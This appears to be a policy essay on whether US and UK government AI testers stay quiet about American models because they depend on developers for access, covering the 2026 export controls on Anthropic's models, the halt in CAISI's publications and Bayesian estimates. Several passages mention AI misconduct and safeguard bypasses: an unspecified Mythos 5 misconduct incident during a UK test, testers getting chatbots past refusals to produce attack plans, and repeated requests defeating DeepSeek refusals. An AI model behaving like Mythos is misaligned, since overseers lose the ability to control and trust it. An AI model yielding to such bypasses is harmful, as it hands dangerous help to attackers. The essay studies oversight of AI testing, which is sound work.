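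Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

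The government acted after Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several less capable models could find the same software flaws.

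On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside those partners.

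Other developers will have noticed the shutdown. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". A company that refused to lend CAISI its next model because of a harsh report would offend the department that had just shut down a competitor's best product, so q should be low for CAISI.

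That protection is limited because the Commerce Department's leadership, not CAISI's testers, has the power to impose export controls. Officials can use that power to get more access while keeping the results to themselves. This power can also make the government's verdicts harder to trust. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that secret testing rules invite suspicion of cronyism when officials approve a model and raise similar questions when they block one.

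The public learned CAISI's view of Fable 5 from Anthropic, which benefited from the favourable finding. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It gave no figures from CAISI and didn't describe the tests, though CAISI gives such detail about Chinese models.

Britain has no comparable power over American exports. Read literally, the June directive even covered UK AISI's British staff, so American officials, as well as developers, can interrupt British testing. Yet UK AISI has been much franker about American models than its American counterpart. If fear of losing access were the main reason testers stayed quiet, UK AISI should be the more guarded of the two.

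### What developers gain from lending

Developers also have their own reasons to keep giving government testers access. The testers find flaws that the company can fix before criminals use them, and the public pays for the work. Giving access also lets a company cite the testing in an argument. On the evening the June directive arrived, Anthropic pointed out in a statement that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

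But this defence works only if people believe the testers would have reported a serious failure. A developer therefore benefits from a tester's reputation for candour, even though it would prefer a gentler report on its own model. If it punished the tester for every unwelcome finding, people would soon stop trusting that tester's praise.

### The testers' weak bargaining position

Researchers who study outside testing nevertheless worry more about the tester's independence than about the developer's. Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test borrowed models, so they know the problem first-hand and also have an interest in better terms. They want auditors to be free from commercial or political influence, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

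Government testers are in a better position in one respect, because taxpayers fund them. That could change as developers offer them more than access to models. Anthropic's June commitments include "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". Free computing power could become hard for an agency as small as CAISI to give up. CAISI would then lose more than an early look at the next Claude if it quarreled with Anthropic, so A would be larger in the rule above.

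Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each require information that the other wants to keep private. They find that existing methods of giving access rarely consider the evaluator's privacy, and warn that without privacy it can be difficult to trust an evaluator's independence or results.

When a tester runs a model on the developer's servers, the developer may learn of a bad result before the tester starts writing the report, if it can read the prompts and answers. It can then prepare a reply, or complain to the tester's superiors while the report is still a draft. Bucknall and colleagues also note that a developer could have an incentive to supply one version for evaluation and sell another. A tester that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids both problems.

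### What happened to stock analysts

Financial researchers have studied a similar dependence among stock analysts, with far more data. Analysts forecast a company's earnings and recommend buying or selling its shares. They do this better if the company's managers talk to them, and managers can choose which analysts to talk to.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers reward friendly analysts with more information. They couldn't listen in on private conversations, so they looked at earnings forecasts. An analyst who gets more information from a company should become better at forecasting its earnings, relative to other analysts who follow it. They compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after a recommendation. They used about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's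 *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations improved more than those who issued less favourable ones. They might have improved for reasons other than private information, such as paying closer attention to a company after recommending it. But in October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped public companies from giving inside information to selected analysts, and the researchers found the effect before the rule but not after it, as we would expect if private information had caused the difference. However, the data cover less than two years under the rule, so a smaller effect could have persisted undetected.

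Favouritism survived in a more public form. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, studied transcripts of calls held after the rule took effect. On these calls, managers present results and choose who asks questions. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Those who downgraded a company took part less afterwards, but only if they were not prestigious. The working paper *Playing Favorites* gives the example of Sealed Air, which eleven analysts covered in April 2007. The company let only a few analysts with favourable views take part in its earnings call.

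Access to managers still helped analysts. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, found that analysts whose firms hosted a company's managers at investor conferences made more accurate forecasts, and that their recommendation changes moved share prices more.

Self-restraint also depends on analysts responding to the favours or the threat. Michael Clement and James Westphal found some evidence that they do in a survey with thousands of responses from 2000 to 2003, in which 63% of analysts reported receiving favours from executives. The University of Texas at Austin's *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007) reports that analysts who received at least two favours were half as likely as those who received none to downgrade a company after poor results. Executives may have done favours mainly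 for analysts who already liked the company, so the favours may not explain the whole difference. In *The effect of issuing biased earnings forecasts on analysts' access to management*, Ke and Yu (2006) also found evidence that, before the 2000 rule, analysts biased their forecasts to please managers and benefited from it.

### How far the comparison goes

These studies make the access explanation plausible. People who control access use it to reward friendly judgements, and some of those who need access seem to adjust their judgements in response. But a company with eleven analysts can snub one and still reach investors through the other ten, whereas a developer that wants to show that a government has tested its model can't easily replace CAISI or the UK AISI. Analysts also lack the leverage of export controls.

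Government testers are in some ways more vulnerable to losing access than financial analysts are. If a developer stops lending them an unreleased model, they can't examine it at all, whereas an analyst who loses a manager's favour can still read the company's accounts and publish a forecast.

Mayew's result about prestige may be the most relevant one. If it applies to AI testers, a well-known and well-funded tester can publish criticism and keep its access, while a small one has to be careful. That would fit UK AISI's experience with OpenAI, and CAISI's small budget would put it closer to the analysts who lost their turn to speak. Two institutes and a handful of critical reports are too few to test this the way Mayew could with his transcripts. A test would also have to separate the effect of prestige from that of the instructions each institute gets from its government.

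## Why did the US testing centre stop publishing in 2026?

CAISI's most recent model evaluation is its report on Kimi K3, published with UK AISI on July 23, 2026. About six weeks earlier, a newspaper had reported that White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The administration does not appear to have confirmed this or announced a reason. Such an order would cover both borrowed and downloaded models, so it could explain CAISI's silence even if CAISI had no fear of losing access.

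The table gives the main events of 2026 and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes CAISI's new director within days | Press reports |
| May 11 | Commerce's announcement of three testing agreements is gone from its website | Reporters checked the site |
| June 2 | Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing | Official act |
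| About June 8 | The press reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing | Unnamed people |
| July | CAISI publishes its evaluation of GLM-5.2 | Official publication |
| July 20 | News breaks that the next director, Chris Fall, has resigned | Confirmed departure |
| July 23 | CAISI and UK AISI publish their report on Kimi K3 | Official publication |
| August 3 and 13 | Democrats in Congress write to the administration | Letters |
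| August 4 | The press reports that the White House's testing framework will stay secret | Press report |
| By September 15 | Protect Democracy receives 132 pages of records, mostly blacked out | Government records |
| October 12 | The press reports that three senior CAISI officials will move to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| November 8 | The press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing research and that its staff report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials, for the reporting line |

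### The June story

The claim that officials gave an order comes from one newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, and the unnamed people who spoke to it. Hindustan Times carried the full article, by the Journal's reporter Amrith Ramkumar. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed the Journal's story on June 10 and credited the newspaper, but did not confirm it.

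Those people said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to "halt publication of its model assessments" while the government implemented the June 2 executive order. The order asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CAISI could continue testing models for use inside the government.

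White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not confirm or deny the order.

There is better evidence that CAISI stopped publishing than that anyone ordered it to. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* stated in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. It didn't say who in Congress had asked, but it may have been referring to Khanna's letter of August 13 to Lutnick. Five Democratic senators had also written on August 3, but MeriTalk describes their letter as a request to explain how the government decides to restrict access to models.

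### Did the order cover Chinese models?

The Journal's article does not distinguish between American and Chinese models, and "model assessments", read literally, includes both. CAISI's publication record supports that reading. It had published no full evaluation of an American model since December 2024, so an order that exempted Chinese models would have left it very little to stop publishing, unless it had an American report ready.

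Yet CAISI published two evaluations of Chinese models the following month. Officials may have approved each one, or the order may have been less strict than the Journal's sources described. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models would give officials a reason to make an exception, though nobody has reported that they made one.

CAISI does not appear to have published a model evaluation between July 23 and the start of December. UK AISI and CAISI updated the Kimi K3 report on August 12, which seems to be the last change to any of these reports. A gap of about 19 weeks is not unusual by itself, since CAISI apparently went 20 weeks without publishing an evaluation between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and nobody suggested then that it had stopped. The reason to think this gap is different is the reporting by the Journal and the Associated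 Press.

CAISI's other public work has continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. The company Scale published it on October 28. CAISI's November draft on test methods is open for comment until February 22, according to NIST. So CAISI still has people who can write for the public, but it no longer publishes judgements of particular models.

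### The case for security secrecy

The timing of the order fits a concern about national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos had shown they could carry out cyberattacks. The Journal called the June 2 executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. A White House memo from the same week discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but not CAISI. Analysts told the Journal that a civilian agency like CAISI could share its findings with the public, but that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

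Later appointments suggest the same thing. On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" the month before.

But the Journal's sources said only that CAISI had to wait while the government implemented the executive order, not that its reports had revealed anything dangerous. In early August, the White House finished the testing framework that the order required, according to Axios reporting cited by MeriTalk. If CAISI had to wait only for the framework, it could have resumed publishing then. Instead, it published two evaluations while the framework was unfinished and none afterwards. Implementation may involve more than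 writing the framework, but no official has said when it will end.

Security is also a weak reason to withhold everything. Anyone, including a hostile government, can download and test the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI reports on. Secrecy is easier to justify for an unreleased American model, because a detailed report could show attackers what the model will soon let them do. Even then, a tester can withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest.

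The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in November. It had tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling their developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four gave information that could help someone carry out a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got around these protections. GAO named the products but withheld its prompts, the attack instructions and which model had produced which plan. This makes the report less useful for choosing between the products, but the public learned that the safeguards had failed. Because GAO works for Congress, the White House couldn't have stopped it as easily as it could stop CAISI.

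### The secret framework

The White House also won't publish the framework under which the government tests models, Axios reported on August 4. Juan Londoño writes in Homeland Security News Wire that this leaves unknown, among other things, which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use and which "trusted partners" may use a model early. He accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a "covered model". It is hard to see how that definition would help an attacker.

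Protect Democracy's lawsuit has revealed little more. The group received 132 pages in September, and Marcus found almost nothing in them except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussion. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that it would continue the case.

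None of these records explains why CAISI stopped publishing reports, but they show that White House officials prefer secrecy about AI testing even when no company's model or test result is involved.

### The case for political control

White House officials had intervened in CAISI before June. In April they asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials told the Journal that they blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. That month, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. If so, Cairncross already had a management role at CAISI, with Lutnick's consent, when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

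Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) could not establish why Commerce's announcement of those testing agreements disappeared in May. The Journal's sources later said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished the executive order. This looks like a smaller version of the June instruction. Officials were still deciding who would control testing and did not want CAISI announcing anything in the meantime.

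The Journal also reported that some administration officials thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies were trying to gain more control over model evaluation. Others complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

By autumn the White House was taking over more of CAISI's management. CNA reports that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press then said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that this could politicise CAISI's decisions, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

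NIST has withheld test results before. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that NIST finished a study of attacks on several AI systems, including Meta's open-weight Llama, late in the Biden administration and never published it after Trump took office. MPost is a minor outlet, and its explanation, that the study might have conflicted with the new administration's policies, is hard to verify.

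The evidence for political control is strong on who made the decision but weaker on why they made it. Officials would have had reason to control what CAISI published whether they wanted to protect national security, win a bureaucratic fight or avoid embarrassing results.

### The case that officials were protecting industry

Critics also told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to technology companies. The administration has been reluctant to supervise the companies closely. In June, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, and in September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

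These facts show a preference for light regulation, but not that anyone stopped CAISI's reports to help a company. OpenAI called in a policy paper for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. A company could want a stronger tester and still want the findings kept private, but this makes it unlikely that OpenAI asked for the centre to be weakened. OpenAI also kept lending models to UK AISI after it published critical results.

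The halt also deprived American companies of good publicity. CAISI had repeatedly found Chinese models less capable than the best American ones, and Lutnick had used one of its reports to promote American AI. The five senators argued that secrecy was harming American developers, because customers who fear that a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. Officials trying to help American companies would have had good reason to let CAISI keep reporting on Chinese models.

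### The case that CAISI lost its staff and leaders

CAISI had severe staffing problems in 2026. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Fall, who succeeded the director forced out in April, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director, and the Associated Press mentions other departures. Running hundreds of tests and checking the results takes skilled people, and an acting director with another job might be reluctant to approve a controversial report.

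Staff losses probably explain part of the silence since July, but they can't explain the June order. Fall was still in charge when the Journal reported the order, and CAISI published its Kimi K3 report three days after news of his resignation. The November draft on test methods suggests that the centre can still complete substantial work. A staff shortage would more likely lead to shorter and less frequent reports than to none.

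White House officials most likely decided to control what CAISI published, and security was probably the main reason they gave each other in June. The loss of CAISI's leaders then probably made it harder to resume publishing. The motive is a guess. Similar reasons can be hard to tell apart even when officials explain their decisions, as they did at the Pentagon that summer.

### A parallel at the Pentagon

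The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that checks whether new weapons work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how members of Congress demanded to know in August 2026 why the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The law requires the office to put its annual reports online, but people now need a Defense Department access card to read them.

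A Defense Department official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. Critics suspected an attempt to avoid oversight, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

This office's reports disappeared even though it had much less reason than CAISI to fear losing access, since an arms manufacturer can hardly refuse to let its main customer test a weapon.

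### What CAISI's silence can show

Silence is evidence that a tester fears losing access only if a fearful tester is more likely to be silent than an unafraid one. Suppose, for illustration, that no order exists and that a fearful tester has an 80% chance of publishing nothing about American models for five months, compared with 40% for an unafraid one. Five months of silence would then double the odds that the tester was afraid.

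If a fearful tester and an unafraid one are both under an order and obey it, both will be silent, so their silence is not evidence of fear. Since the evidence for the June order comes from unnamed people, a reader might be only 75% sure that an order was in force. The fearful tester's chance of silence is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 95%, and the unafraid tester's is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 85%. The ratio is about 1.12, so the silence raises the odds of fear by only about 12%.

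CAISI's silence after June 2026 is therefore not meaningful evidence that its publishing depends on access to models. Access is an even weaker explanation for its silence about Chinese models since July, because CAISI could download those models without asking anyone.

The earlier lack of published evaluations of American models is more informative. CAISI published no full evaluation of one in the nearly 18 months between December 2024 and the reported order, although it tested them throughout its agreements with developers and published on Chinese models for much of that time. CAISI was under some political influence in that period too, since the administration gave it new instructions in 2025 and White House officials reportedly helped manage it from April 2026.

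## Does access explain the difference, or does nationality?

CAISI's silence about American models before June 2026 could come from how it gets access to them or from what the US government wants it to write about. The two explanations usually predict the same publications, because nearly all the Chinese models CAISI has evaluated are open-weight, while nearly all the leading American ones are closed. Their predictions differ only for open-weight American models and closed Chinese ones.

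| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Access: frank. Mandate: frank. | Access: guarded if borrowed, frank if bought. Mandate: frank. |
| American | Access: frank. Mandate: guarded. | Access: guarded if borrowed, frank if bought. Mandate: guarded. |

"Guarded" here includes publishing nothing. Testers who borrow access from a developer and testers who buy it need separate predictions, because a tester with an ordinary customer account owes the developer nothing and risks little except losing the account. The Government Accountability Office's blunt report on four American chatbots, which it tested without telling their developers, fits the prediction for testers who buy access.

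### American models that anyone can download

OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron models are American and open-weight. If access explains the difference, CAISI should write about them as freely as it writes about DeepSeek.

CAISI has published results for gpt-oss only as a comparison in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. Its five known evaluations since 2025 all focused on Chinese models, though it may also have given an American open-weight model its own report. The study that NIST reportedly shelved in 2025 also covered an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama.

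American open-weight models may not be good enough to get a report, so this may not be the evidence for the mandate explanation that it looks like. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, writes that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published open-weight models, but that these are "just not as good as the Chinese ones". If so, a tester looking for the most dangerous model that criminals can download would keep choosing Chinese ones, whatever its government wanted. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber ability when it came out.

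That reason is less convincing for gpt-oss. CAISI counted more than 20 times as many downloads of gpt-oss as of Kimi K2 Thinking, yet it wrote the report on Kimi K2 Thinking. If CAISI chose models by how many people use them, it would have started with gpt-oss.

OpenAI also complicates the test because it lends CAISI its closed models. CAISI could lose early access to the next GPT if it published a harsh report on gpt-oss, so under the access explanation it might be somewhat cautious even about a model it can download. Meta and Nvidia are better test cases, since neither is among the five companies known to have testing agreements with CAISI. A blunt CAISI report on Nemotron would be good evidence for the access explanation. If Nvidia released the leading open-weight model and CAISI still ignored it, that would be good evidence for the mandate explanation.

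### How did the testers reach Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 looks like the opposite test. It is a Chinese model, but the public could not yet download it when the institutes reported on it, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The access explanation predicts that the institutes would be cautious about K3 only if Moonshot had given them early access.

The institutes have not disclosed how they accessed K3, but they most likely used Moonshot's ordinary paid service. Moonshot was then offering K3 only on its own platform, so the alternatives were a private arrangement with Moonshot or an early copy of the weights, and there is no sign of either. The limits on the testing are also consistent with use of the paid service. UK AISI had planned to give K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2, including 70 of its own short hacking tasks, once it could download the weights. In the joint report,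 UK AISI and CAISI gave no results for those tasks and attributed the smaller selection of tests to K3's "hosting setup".

The two institutes may not have wanted to send private test questions to a Chinese company's servers. They had avoided the developers' own services when testing the earlier Chinese models. But they ran K3 on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network, so they were evidently willing to expose some private material. Slow responses or usage limits could also have made a longer set of tests impractical.

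If the testers paid for access to K3, their frank report doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. If Moonshot had lent them the model, their adverse finding about its safeguards would be weak evidence against the access explanation. Moonshot had already promised to release the weights to everyone within days, so it had little access to withdraw.

A second opportunity came in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It isn't known whether CAISI tested the model in that time, or asked to.

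Better tests of whether access or nationality explains the difference may come if Chinese developers become less open. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report in November 2026 that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would have to buy access to those models, ask for it or go without.

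### What Washington asked for

Before the centre published anything about Chinese models, politicians wanted it to study them. On May 23, 2025, the House China Committee (2025) announced that its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had written to Lutnick because they wanted the US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, to confront the threat from China's AI directly. LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat* lists their suggestions, including evaluating the most advanced Chinese models for security vulnerabilities and comparing them with American ones. Lutnick renamed the institute eleven days after the committee's announcement.

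In July 2025, the White House included similar ideas as instructions in its AI Action Plan. It told CAISI to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It also asked for assessments of security flaws in adversaries' systems, of how American and adversary systems compare, and of how widely people use foreign AI. It asked CAISI to work with developers to test American frontier models for national security risks, but did not include a matching instruction to publish.

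CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes CAISI's first DeepSeek report as a product of the plan, and the report follows these instructions closely. The instructions are why a technical testing centre asked models politically sensitive questions and counted downloads. Open weights made that work easier, but they were not the reason CAISI chose those subjects.

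CAISI, a small agency, may have written about Chinese models because the White House told it to, and had little time for anything else. In that case, nobody needed to suppress a report. But the mandate explains the Chinese reports better than the missing American ones, because CAISI could have published a short summary of some finished tests on released American models without much extra work.

The American centre published its two full reports on borrowed American models under the Biden administration and apparently none under the Trump administration. It depended on developers for access throughout, but its political instructions changed, which favours its mandate over access as the explanation. This comparison is more direct but still imperfect, because the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic changed too.

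### What officials did with the findings

Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to promote American AI and warn against relying on foreign models. Members of Congress have since used NIST's findings to argue for restrictions. In the foreword to their November report, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, say NIST identified a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They conclude that Chinese models no longer lag safely behind American ones in cybersecurity.

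Lutnick treated poor Chinese results as proof of American dominance, while the committee chairmen treated good Chinese results as proof of a threat. Because officials can use either kind of result, their enthusiasm for CAISI's reports isn't evidence that CAISI slanted them, but they do have a reason to want a steady supply of reports on Chinese models.

That supply may have continued longer than CAISI's list of full evaluations suggests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST described GLM-5.3, released in August, as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months. This closely resembles CAISI's July verdict on GLM-5.2, so the newspaper may have confused the two versions. If NIST did assess GLM-5.3, it broke its post-July silence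 to report on a Chinese model, which would further support the mandate explanation.

The House report makes 12 recommendations. They include systematically evaluating Chinese models and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want to build on an existing order that bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

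The committees also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with shared facilities for evaluating them. The government would therefore help to test Chinese models so that officials could decide what to restrict, and American models so that developers could improve their products. Officials would have an obvious use for a public report on a Chinese model's flaws, but an American developer might need only a private one.

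The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the risks in Chinese models. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and says any AI system might have security risks that are hard to detect. If he is right, the warning is a reason to test all AI systems more thoroughly, but no special reason to publish only about Chinese ones.

These recommendations came too late to have influenced any of CAISI's known evaluations. They show that the demand for reports on Chinese models has lasted and now comes with proposals to ban the models.

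### Britain, where both countries are foreign

Britain is a useful comparison because American and Chinese developers are both foreign to it. If the main influence is testers' dependence on developers for access, UK AISI should be franker about the Chinese models it can download than about the American models it can test only with the developers' cooperation. If testers are simply protecting domestic companies, UK AISI should treat both groups about equally.

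UK AISI's record does not fit the access explanation well. Its harshest published findings are about American models that developers gave it access to, and they include the August incident and GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. It also held back findings about some models it could download. Through most of 2025, its internal tests showed open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, but it did not publish its first analysis of that gap until July 2026.

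In that analysis, UK AISI named both American and Chinese models on the same charts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. So UK AISI was willing to rank two American companies' models against each other, even though it depends on both companies for access. It reported just as plainly that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task and that repeating the request got around this.

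Britain is an American ally, and its government hopes its agreements with American developers will help the British economy. These ties give it a reason to treat American companies leniently, which makes UK AISI's critical reports more impressive. But British businesses also benefit from cheap Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain shouldn't follow any American restrictions on those models, and that a model's origin is of little help in deciding how to govern it.

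The two institutes' work on GLM-5.2 allows a closer comparison, because both could download the model. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks, and CAISI judged the two models similar in cyber ability overall. The institutes work together, so their findings aren't fully independent, but their close agreement suggests that CAISI's instructions had more influence on which models it wrote about than on the scores it gave them.

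The joint report on Kimi K3 leaves American models unnamed, whereas UK AISI had named such models when it wrote without an American co-author. This slightly favours the mandate explanation, but a single hurried report could easily be an exception.

Britain is also only one country, and its behaviour may reflect UK AISI's reputation or larger budget. The number of critical reports is an imperfect measure of candour. UK AISI wrote about Mythos 5's misconduct partly because it happened during one of UK AISI's tests, and no Chinese model is known to have caused a comparable incident for UK AISI to report.

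### Are governments filling a gap?

Governments might also publish more about Chinese models because Chinese developers publish so little about safety. A tester with limited time would then have good reason to write about the models whose risks the public knows least about.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose about safety. According to the Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It looked for specific results from safety tests, such as tests of harmful output, jailbreaking, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It didn't count results that it couldn't match to a named model, or general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

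Only 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%) had such a result, and nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of those models privately.

The 3.6% figure probably overstates the problem for the most important models. It covers an average of about 95 releases per company, so many were probably small models or minor variants that few people would expect a company to test for dangerous abilities. SemiAnalysis' finding about frontier models is more worrying. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

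SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety documents for some major models, but a fair count would also include their minor releases and those of other American companies. The American rate is probably higher than 3.6%, but the study doesn't show by how much.

If CAISI wanted to fill this gap, that would explain some of its choices. It tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and DeepSeek's censorship, subjects on which Chinese companies disclose little. But its report on V4 Pro concentrated on capability and price, for which DeepSeek had already published its own benchmark scores and a price list, and did not supply the missing safety results. The explanation also doesn't fit UK AISI's record well, because UK AISI has written most about American developers, which disclose more.

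Companies can also publish tests of open-weight models. The Straits Times reports that Irregular, an AI security firm, and Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, both published tests of GLM-5.3. Anthropic found that relatively simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards. Open weights let a company criticise a competitor's product without permission. This fits the access explanation, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish.

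CAISI may write more about Chinese models because their developers publish few safety tests, or because studying those models is part of its mandate. These explanations are hard to separate because both predict more reports on Chinese models, open or closed. A Chinese developer that published thorough safety tests would help to distinguish them. If CAISI kept writing about that developer at the same length, a lack of published tests could not be the main reason.

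### How much can so few cases settle?

The next table counts the main publications by the kind of model each was meant to assess. It leaves out NIST's reported verdict on GLM-5.3.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | CAISI: four reports on six models. UK AISI: one report on two of those models. | One joint report, on Kimi K3 before its weights came out. |
| American | CAISI: gpt-oss, as a comparison model. | Two joint reports in 2024. UK AISI: at least seven more of its own. |

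Most of the evidence concerns Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones, where access and nationality predict the same behavior from CAISI. The cases are also not fully independent, because the six Chinese models CAISI downloaded came from only three companies, and CAISI wrote all four reports under the same instructions.

A calculation shows how much evidence the American open-weight cell can provide. Suppose CAISI ignored nationality when it chose the subjects of its four reports on downloaded models. If a share s of the models worth a report were American, the chance of all four reports being about Chinese models would be (1 − s)⁴. The mandate explanation makes that outcome almost certain, so the outcome is about 1/(1 − s)⁴ times as likely under that explanation as it would be if CAISI ignored nationality.

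| American share of models worth a report | Chance that all four reports are about Chinese models | Evidence for the mandate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 25% | 32% | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 16 to 1 |

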